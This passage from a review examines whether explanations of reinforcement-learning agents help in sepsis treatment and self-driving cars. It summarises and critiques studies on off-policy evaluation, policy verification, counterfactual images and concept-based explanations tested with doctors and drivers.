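
The drug reduces the risk of death in both groups. But the agent can't distinguish the groups, so it learns only from the last row and withholds the drug. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, critics found that early agents did systematically undertreat patients with more severe sepsis and gave some recommendations that made no sense.

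Judging a finished policy is just as hard. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a policy's return from data on decisions that someone else made. One approach gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. If the policy always chooses an action that doctors choose half of the time, a matching patient's weight doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 after ten steps, so the estimate can depend on just a few patients. Another approach learns Q-values for the policy from the records, but it has to extrapolate for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

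*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the estimates can diverge. The researchers scored several policies on 500 patients, from −1 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best).

| Policy | Weighting combined with learned values | Learned values only |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.67 | 0.57 |
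| Agent modelled on the AI Clinician | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Random doses | −1.50 | 0.40 |
| Their own policy | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The agent modelled on the AI Clinician is far worse than doctors by one estimate and better by the other. The first estimate for random doses is impossible, because it is worse than if every patient died immediately. Both figures have very wide margins of error. A reader who saw only the second column would have no reason to suspect a problem.

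### Which records does the estimate depend on?

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, try to make such estimates open to inspection by doctors. A *transition* is one step of a trajectory: a patient's condition, the treatment, the reward and the condition that followed. The influence of transition j is the relative change in the policy's estimated value v when the program leaves that transition out:

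influence = |v₋ⱼ − v| / |v|

If the estimate is −10 with the transition and −9 without it, the influence is 10%. In the version they tested, the estimate for a patient is an average over similar patients who received the same treatment, so a transition with few similar cases tends to have more influence. They derived formulas that give the exact influence of every transition without repeating the whole evaluation each time. The program then applies three rules:

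- If no transition has an influence above 5%, the estimate passes this check.
- If some do, a doctor decides whether they are typical of what happens to such patients. If one isn't, the researchers can remove it, limit their conclusion to patients it doesn't affect, or reject the estimate.
- If an influential transition leads to a situation in which no similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next, the records can't be used to evaluate the policy. No doctor needs to look at it.

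They first tried this on a simulator of tumour growth, where they could compute the policy's true value. When the program flagged nothing, the estimate was less than 1% off. When it found a dead end of the kind in the third rule, the error was 38%. In two other cases it flagged transitions for review. The error was 8% in the case where they were typical of the simulated disease, and 23% in the case where they were extreme outliers. These are four selected examples, and the researchers assumed that a doctor would tell the typical transitions from the outliers.

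They then worked with an intensive care specialist on real records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, a common problem in sepsis. The policy under evaluation recommended whatever treatment doctors had most often given to the 50 most similar patients. The program flagged six of the 6,863 transitions. In one, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply and nobody treated it. The patient was alert, had normal urine output and had normal blood pressure just before and after, so the specialist concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a harmless dip. In another, a patient deteriorated suddenly but got no treatment until the next time step, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected the two records, the program no longer flagged them.

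Without the method, probably no one would have found these two errors among thousands of records. But nobody knows the policy's true value for these patients, so the study can't show that the corrections made the estimate more accurate. Letting an expert correct or delete inconvenient records could also make the estimate less accurate.

The method can't detect the problem with the 200 patients either. Removing any one patient changes each death rate by at most 5% of its value, so the program would flag nothing, even though the comparison between the rates is badly wrong. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't cover every way an estimate can fail.

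### Verifying a policy and finding what it relies on

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses COOL-MC, a program that both verifies agents and explains their choices. The paper starts from ICU-Sepsis, a published model of sepsis treatment that other researchers built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III records. The model has 716 patient conditions, each described by 47 features, and the AI Clinician's 25 actions.

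Because the model is small, the program can compute the probability of survival under the best possible policy (87.5%) and the worst (63.3%). No policy can keep the probability of severe organ dysfunction below 44.3%. Gross then trained a neural network, first to imitate the best policy and then by reinforcement learning with a shield that replaced every inferior action. A check with COOL-MC confirmed that the probability of survival under the network's policy is also 87.5%.

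Two methods then showed which features the network uses. *Feature pruning* cuts a feature's connections to the network and recomputes the probability of survival. *Permutation importance* shuffles a feature's values among the patient conditions and checks how often the network changes its choice. Both identified the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, which was the most important feature in 93.4% of conditions. Gross suspects that the network has learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organs. The network could therefore choose badly in a hospital with different dosing habits, much as the delivery robot fails in a building with different lighting.

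No measure of performance, including the survival figure, would have raised this suspicion, but it is still unconfirmed. The network was trained on 716 fixed sets of features, so it may use the last dose mainly to tell similar conditions apart. Gross does not test the suspicion directly, either by changing the last dose while keeping the patient's other features the same or by running the network on another hospital's data.

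The survival figures, like any verification result, hold only for the model. Its probabilities come from the same records that can make a helpful drug look harmful. If ICU-Sepsis contains that error, COOL-MC will prove that a harmful policy is the best one. Gross stresses that the results shouldn't guide medical practice.

### Attention, patient groups and written reasons

*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) offers doctors three kinds of explanation. Attention weights show how much emphasis the agent's network puts on each feature. A clustering program sorts new patients into groups with a low, intermediate or high risk of death. A language model receives the patient's data, the recommended treatment and passages from a medical knowledge base, and writes a reason for the recommendation, such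 as persistently low blood pressure.

None of the three reliably shows why the system recommends a treatment. The attention weights belong to the reinforcement learning agent, but two other models trained to predict treatments can overrule it, and the weights don't explain those models' choices. The risk groups describe only the patients, and they appear to contain a mistake, since the published list puts two clusters in both the low-risk and the high-risk group. The language model writes its reason after the decision, so it would also have to justify a bad recommendation.

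The system's reported accuracy is 83%, which appears to be how often it chose the same treatment as the doctors, out of four options. This doesn't show that patients would do better, because an agent that copied doctors perfectly would score 100%. The researchers gave two examples of the written reasons but didn't test any of the explanations on doctors.

Pei and colleagues also generate reasons after the decision, but their claim is more modest and better supported. They say the text is meant to show a doctor the relevant data, not to describe how their system chose the treatment. In 1,000 test decisions, the reasons followed the data. For example, they mentioned shock more often when the patient had higher lactate, a sign of poor circulation.

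### Do explanations change what doctors prescribe?

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor et al., 2023) tested the AI Clinician's recommendations on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. The doctors saw each patient's medical data, either alone or with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The table shows how much the extra information changed the average dose for the same patients.

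| Extra information | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no additional effect. Doctors rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher didn't follow the explained recommendations more closely. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study, people's opinion of an explanation poorly predicted its effect.

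The content of the explanation may partly account for this result. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the average of their cluster. This explains why the AI Clinician treats the patient as a typical member of that cluster, but not why the recommended dose should help. Some doctors said that the features made little physiological sense. The result is therefore evidence only against this simple kind of explanation.

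A larger change in dose wouldn't necessarily have been a success either, because nobody knows the right doses for these patients. A useful explanation might even make doctors follow an agent less often, if it helps them notice bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They placed 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, and made two of the six unsafe by choosing extreme doses. A screen next to the bed showed four explanations:

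- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, according to its Q-value
- the predicted effect on short-term mortality
- the five most important features
- the three most influential training examples

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They caught 92% of the unsafe ones if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are included. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 doctors, who fixated on the screen 37% more often after unsafe recommendations, but not significantly more often on the explanations. Festor and colleagues therefore question whether explanations protect patients from unsafe advice.

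The experiment partly supports this doubt but can't settle it, because all doctors had access to the explanations and there was no comparison group without them. Extreme doses are also easy to recognise, and a doctor who already knows that a dose is dangerous has little reason to read why the system recommends it. Explanations could matter more when advice is wrong but plausible. The two studies are more credible because several of the AI Clinician's developers took part in both and reported results that don't favour explanations.

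Sivaraman and colleagues ask whether a recommendation is the right thing to show doctors. They observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then had 25 doctors think aloud while using several prototypes on difficult sepsis cases. The prototypes showed information such as unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and the risk of needing a further drug under a plan the doctor had selected. Doctors found such information valuable when it concerned a part of the decision they were unsure about, fitted their current goals and added to what they already knew. The study describes how doctors reason with this information but doesn't establish whether it improves treatment.

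### How far has the evidence come?

Zhao divides the evidence that a medical agent needs into six levels. The table adds what explanations have contributed to each level in the studies above.

| Level | Evidence required | Contribution of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Doctors and others affected agree that the states, actions and rewards make sense | Very little |
| Identification | The records contain enough comparable patients and the reasons for their treatment | Dead ends and recording errors found by Gottesman and colleagues, but not missing reasons |
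| Estimation | Several estimates of the policy's value, with margins of error and simple alternatives for comparison | The transitions on which an estimate depends |
| Stress testing | The policy still works for subgroups, other hospitals and changed conditions | A possible weakness found by Gross, not yet tested |
| Prospective study | The agent helps when doctors use it on current patients | None |
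| Monitoring | The benefit lasts after introduction | None |

Zhao's scheme is a proposal based on a selective review, not an official standard, but it shows the gap clearly. The experiments by Nagendran, Festor and their colleagues belong just below the fifth level, because doctors made the decisions but no patient received the doses.

New policies continue to appear at the lower levels. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used one database to train an agent to dose steroids and another to test it. The policy by Pei and colleagues had a clear advantage over doctors in the Boston records, but at a hospital in Beijing the estimated advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

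In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues mentioned an ongoing prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician, but neither Festor and colleagues nor Zhao reports a result from it. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, hospitals had not adopted any sepsis treatment recommender of this kind by April 2026. Prospective tests are possible in other areas of medicine. Zhao cites an experiment in which an agent controlled the anaesthesia of human volunteers, and studies that randomise the messages a phone sends to encourage exercise. The messaging studies are easier to justify because a wrong message does much less harm than a wrong dose of vasopressor.

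### Can an explanation replace a trial?

Even a perfect explanation of what a policy responds to doesn't show what happens to patients treated according to it, which takes a trial to find out. For example, any doctor can understand the rule that vasopressors should be started before the patient has received the full amount of fluid. The rule has a sensible rationale, and *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, found that it has the effects doctors expect, with patients needing less fluid at first and reaching their target blood pressure sooner. Yet two large randomised trials found that it doesn't improve survival when doctors apply it to all patients. Studies based on records had disagreed with one another, which the review attributes mainly to differences in how ill the patients were and in how the studies defined early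 treatment. Since even this simple rule needed randomised trials, a neural network needs them too, even if it comes with an explanation.

A trial also tests what doctors do with the advice, which no explanation of the policy covers. In the simulated ward, doctors changed their prescription after 46% of recommendations, so patients would receive a mixture of the agent's policy and the doctors' own. Festor and colleagues mention an alert system for kidney injury that did well on past records but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

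The case is stronger for using explanations to decide which policies deserve a trial. Trials are slow and expose patients to risk, while researchers can train a new policy in days. A dead end in the records is enough to show that nobody can yet estimate a policy's value. An agent that mostly repeats the last dose should pass a test with altered doses before it is tried on patients. Both checks take little effort, and a policy that fails them can go back to its developers without harming anyone.

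Doctors who screen policies this way may reject a good one because its reasons look strange to them, even though learning from thousands of records is partly meant to find patterns that doctors have missed. In the simulated ward, doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. They may also approve a bad policy because a language model gave a convincing reason for it. During screening, doctors should therefore give no weight to how fluent an explanation is, and a policy that surprises them should be tested further instead of being rejected immediately. Nobody has yet measured how well explanations help doctors tell good policies from bad ones, because that would require trial results for policies that passed the screening and for some that failed.

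A policy that passes could next run silently, making recommendations for current patients that no doctor sees. If the recommendations prove sound, a randomised trial could assign some doctors to work without the agent, some to see its recommendations, and some to see the recommendations with explanations. Comparing patient outcomes between the last two groups would show whether the explanations help patients.

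## What have explanations achieved in driving?

A driving agent, unlike a dosing agent, can learn by trial and error because it can crash in a simulator without hurting anyone. But reinforcement learning is only one of several ways to build a self-driving car. The software usually has three parts: perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes to follow it. Perception mostly learns from labelled recordings. Planners may follow rules, search through possible manoeuvres, imitate human drivers or learn from rewards.

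Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, describe rule-based planners as predictable but often unable to handle complex traffic, and learned planners as adaptable but less transparent and occasionally unsafe. They combined one of each and added a central safety check. In simulation, the combined system had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for either planner alone.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned planner with the best-documented explanations on a real car. The planner learned from 80 hours of human driving by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from experts' behaviour, so it never tried out actions to see what reward they produced. Some companies also refine planners by reinforcement learning in simulation, but they publish too little to show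 how much of the driving on public roads in 2026 results from this training.

### One braking event, three explanations

During tests on a private track, a car from the robotaxi developer Motional kept stopping beside a traffic cone although nothing blocked its way. Suppose the car does this on a public road and a van hits it from behind.

| Person | Question | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Is this normal, and should I do anything? | "Stopping for a vehicle ahead", shown immediately |
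| Engineer | What triggers the stop, and where else will it happen? | The planner treats this place like scenes with a stopped vehicle, with or without the cone |
| Investigator | What caused the collision, and who could have prevented it? | A timed record of what the sensors detected and which part of the software ordered the stop |

A passenger who can see that the road is clear learns from the message that the car is wrong, but the same message may reassure someone looking at a phone. The engineer can wait for an explanation but needs to be able to test it, for example by removing the cone. The investigator also needs to know how a careful human would have driven. According to IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human*, the robotaxi company Waymo already compares its cars' driving with a model of how people avoid collisions. None of the experiments below tested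 explanations on investigators.

### Drawing the traffic that would change the decision

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, explain agents that learned by reinforcement learning to drive on a simulated motorway and roundabout. The agents receive the last four images of the traffic and can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The method draws counterfactual states, such as traffic in which an agent that sped up would have slowed down:

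1. Record the agent's images and actions, and compute a saliency map for each situation.
2. Give a generator network the images, the map and a different action.
3. Let the generator draw altered images, while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. This pushes the generator towards realistic traffic.
4. Train the generator so that the agent chooses the requested action, the change can be reversed, and the less salient parts of the images stay the same.

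The last condition uses the penalty

Σ |s − s′| · (1 − m)

where s is a pixel in the original image, s′ the same pixel in the altered one, and m its saliency between 0 and 1. Changing a pixel by 10 costs 1 if its saliency is 0.9, but 8 if its saliency is 0.2.

Samadi and colleagues compared the method with Olson and colleagues' method and with GANterfactual-RL. Each cell of the table shows how often the agent switched to the requested action, then the share of pixels changed. A2C, DQN and PPO are standard training methods.

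| Agent | Olson's method | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, DQN | 100%, 99% | 74%, 80% | 100%, 58% |
| Motorway, PPO | 81%, 89% | 75%, 73% | 100%, 52% |
| Motorway, A2C | 88%, 89% | 78%, 59% | 99%, 49% |
| Roundabout, DQN | Training failed | 82%, 100% | 100%, 48% |
| Roundabout, PPO | Training failed | 73%, 100% | 100%, 45% |
| Roundabout, A2C | Training failed | 28%, 100% | 60%, 48% |

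The saliency maps account for much of the improvement. Without the two training goals that use them, the success rate for the DQN agent on the motorway fell to 77%, and the share of changed pixels rose to 78%. SAFE-RL isn't better on every measure. At the roundabout, GANterfactual-RL changed every pixel, but by much less on average than SAFE-RL did. Such faint changes are probably a worse explanation, because people may not be able to see them.

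In one example, the DQN agent was speeding up. To make it slow down, SAFE-RL surrounded it with other vehicles, and to make it move left, SAFE-RL blocked the lanes ahead and to the right. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy is rational, but a few sensible examples can't rule out that it acts for senseless reasons in other situations. SAFE-RL also discourages changes outside the area the saliency map highlights, so it could miss a fault that the map misses. Samadi and colleagues didn't test the images on people, and an image in which half of the pixels differ from the original may still be hard to interpret.

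### Tracing a decision to a past mistake

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces how an agent acquired its preferences, which a counterfactual image doesn't show. It links them to "bad experiences", training steps in which the car hit something, left the road or came close to doing either. The agent learned by reinforcement learning in the driving simulator CARLA, with some help from a rule-based teacher. It stores its Q-values in a table, so a program can replay the training log exactly while leaving out selected steps.

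At one junction, the agent braked and steered left, valuing this choice 6.14 points higher than accelerating straight ahead. The program then left out a single step from training episode 435, in which the agent had driven straight ahead and off the road. Without that step, the agent would have preferred accelerating by 1.49 points. When the program kept the step but removed its penalty, the agent still preferred braking by 0.48 points. So the agent's caution came mostly from the penalty, but the end of the trip also contributed.

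On the full route, the agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. Versions without the bad experiences, or without their penalties, never reached it. This is unsurprising, since nothing penalised them for driving off the road, so the results for individual decisions are more informative. Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions that such a version got wrong shortly before it failed. In 46 of them, removing a few bad experiences or their penalties made the original agent choose the same wrong action, and in 25 cases one experience was enough to change its choice.

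An engineer could look up these experiences and check whether the agent had learned the right lesson. But this check relies on the table, where each experience directly changes only one entry. In a neural network, every experience changes numbers that the network uses in many other situations, so isolating a single cause would be much harder.

### Explaining a manoeuvre by its causes

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, explain a planner that doesn't learn its policy by reinforcement learning. The planner predicts where other vehicles are going and searches through possible manoeuvres for the best one. Their program, CEMA, answers questions about these manoeuvres in three steps:

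1. Go back to a moment before the manoeuvre.
2. Simulate 100 ways in which the traffic could have developed from there.
3. Compare the simulations in which the car carries out the manoeuvre with those in which it doesn't.

Suppose the car changes lanes in 40 of 100 simulations and reaches its destination in 20 seconds on average, compared with 26 seconds in the other 60. If no other part of the reward differs as much, CEMA's explanation is that changing lanes saves time. To find causes in the surrounding traffic, CEMA goes further back in time and fits a simple statistical model that predicts the manoeuvre from the other vehicles' behaviour. If the car changes lanes in 35 of 50 simulations where the vehicle ahead slows down, but in only 5 of 50 where it doesn't, the slowing vehicle is an important cause.

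In four simulated scenarios, CEMA's answers agreed with explanations that experts had given for the planner's behaviour. They still agreed when the researchers increased the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which gave CEMA 180 possible causes to choose from. These results are encouraging, but the experts were the planner's developers, and two of them also developed CEMA.

The answers also depend on the simulations being realistic. In one scenario, the car enters a junction without giving way, and a passenger asks whether this could have caused a collision. CEMA replies that it would not have, because the other vehicle had stopped to turn left. If the planner's prediction of that driver's next move is wrong, CEMA could use the same prediction to reassure the passenger.

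### The system from Motional and MIT

Kenny and colleagues tested their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network or CW-Net, on a real car. It modifies the planner that learned from human driving:

1. The planner proposes 146 paths.
2. A neural network converts each path, together with the traffic around it, into a list of numbers.
3. A new layer converts these numbers into scores for 8 or 10 named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
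4. A new final layer uses only these scores to rate how human-like each path is, and the car follows the path with the highest rating.

The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged. They trained the new layers to recognise the concepts in labelled scenes and to pick the same paths as the original planner. In a simulation based on recorded traffic, the modified planner's results differed from the original's by less than 1%. But CW-Net recognised the concepts poorly. Its average precision was 23%, which means that, on average, fewer than a quarter of its detections of a concept were correct. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* nevertheless describes the recognition as accurate.

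Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the final layer receives only the concept scores. They add that poor recognition can itself be informative, since it may reveal what the planner fails to distinguish. But the final layer could reproduce the original planner's driving almost perfectly from scores that often didn't match their names. The scores therefore probably carry information that the names don't describe, and the labels on the display may be misleading even though the scores determine the path.

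On the private track, safety drivers watched the concept scores on a screen. The researchers report three surprises:

- The car stopped near a pick-up zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. The screen showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it set off again.
- The car stopped beside the traffic cone, and the screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle". After the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place and the score rose in much the same way.
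- The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate emergency system had stopped the car.

The last case is the most valuable, because the car's behaviour looked safe. The driver noticed the low score and then started the tests at lower speeds. The test with the parked vehicles is weaker evidence for the method. For that concept, the researchers used a version of CW-Net in which the concept scores did not influence the driving, so the explanation was post-hoc.

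They then showed replays of the three events to 9 Motional employees and 30 other people, first without the explanations and then with them. With the explanations, 8 of the employees and 27 of the others moved towards the right reason or became more confident in it. Since the reason was more or less given on the screen, this mainly shows that people could read it. Participants whose understanding improved also tended to better predict what the car would do if something in the scene were different.

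A larger experiment used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. After each of 12 clips, 51 people who saw concept scores and 48 who saw only speed and steering answered questions about the car. The table shows the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the typical variation between participants. Positive numbers mean the concept scores helped.

| Question | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
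|---|---|---|
| What information is the car using? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why is it doing this? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if the situation changed? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The concept scores clearly helped with surprising events, though they helped least with prediction, which matters most to a driver. Kenny and colleagues report no significant effect on ordinary events after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, the −0.51 for ordinary events would be significant, so the scores may have made ordinary driving harder to understand. That would be a serious drawback, because most driving is ordinary.

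For safety, a person drove the car in these recordings while CW-Net ran in the background, and the researchers selected moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show that people predicted what the planner would have done on those roads.

### Do passengers and drivers judge the car better?

Most other experiments with people measure trust or comfort. Gyevnar and colleagues asked 200 people to rate explanations of the planner's manoeuvres in animated videos. CEMA's explanations did about as well as the best ones written by other participants. People who had already rated explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more than people who hadn't, by 0.11 points over a baseline of 1.53. But people wrote most of the explanations in the pool, so the increase can't be credited to CEMA alone. The researchers also didn't test whether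 participants understood the planner better or could tell when it was wrong, so we don't know whether the extra trust was warranted.

*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) and a later dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), report a simulated driving study with 232 people. Errors in the car's explanations made participants less comfortable, less willing to rely on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. They also lost confidence in the car's driving, although it drove just as well as before. People evidently judge the driving partly by the explanations, so convincing explanations might make bad driving look better, but the study didn't test this.

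*A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) examined whether a car should reveal minor errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus. Passengers felt less safe when specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. A manufacturer could avoid this with vague explanations, but passengers would then lose a useful warning that the car often misidentifies objects.

*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) showed 206 licensed drivers pictures of a dashboard with more or less information and asked how they would react, for instance by taking over. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), a preliminary report on an online study of the same question, found that trust depended on both the situation and the amount of information. Choosing "take over" on a form is much easier than grabbing the wheel in time. None of these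 studies shows that explanations help people take over when they should, and only then.

### From the simulator to the road

Researchers have used only simulation to test SAFE-RL, D'BEAST, CEMA, RICE's retrained car and the reckless driver in HighJax. CW-Net has explained a real car as it drove itself, but only on a private track. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a Motional engineer's account of the project (Tomov, 2026), adds that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. A better planner would produce fewer surprises, so explanations might help less often.

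The British company Wayve has gone further by building cars that can explain their decisions in conversational language, according to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*. But as Tomov points out, explanations of this kind may not match what determined the car's path. No company has publicly shown that it uses a tested, faithful explanation method in cars that carry ordinary passengers, though engineers may use such methods internally.

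Tomov thinks technology like CW-Net could become a requirement as regulators ask for more transparency, although the EU's AI Act leaves most rules for cars to vehicle legislation. Before anyone requires it, a company could turn on CW-Net's explanations for a random half of its supervised test drives. Comparing how often safety drivers took over too late or unnecessarily in each half would show whether the explanations make driving safer.
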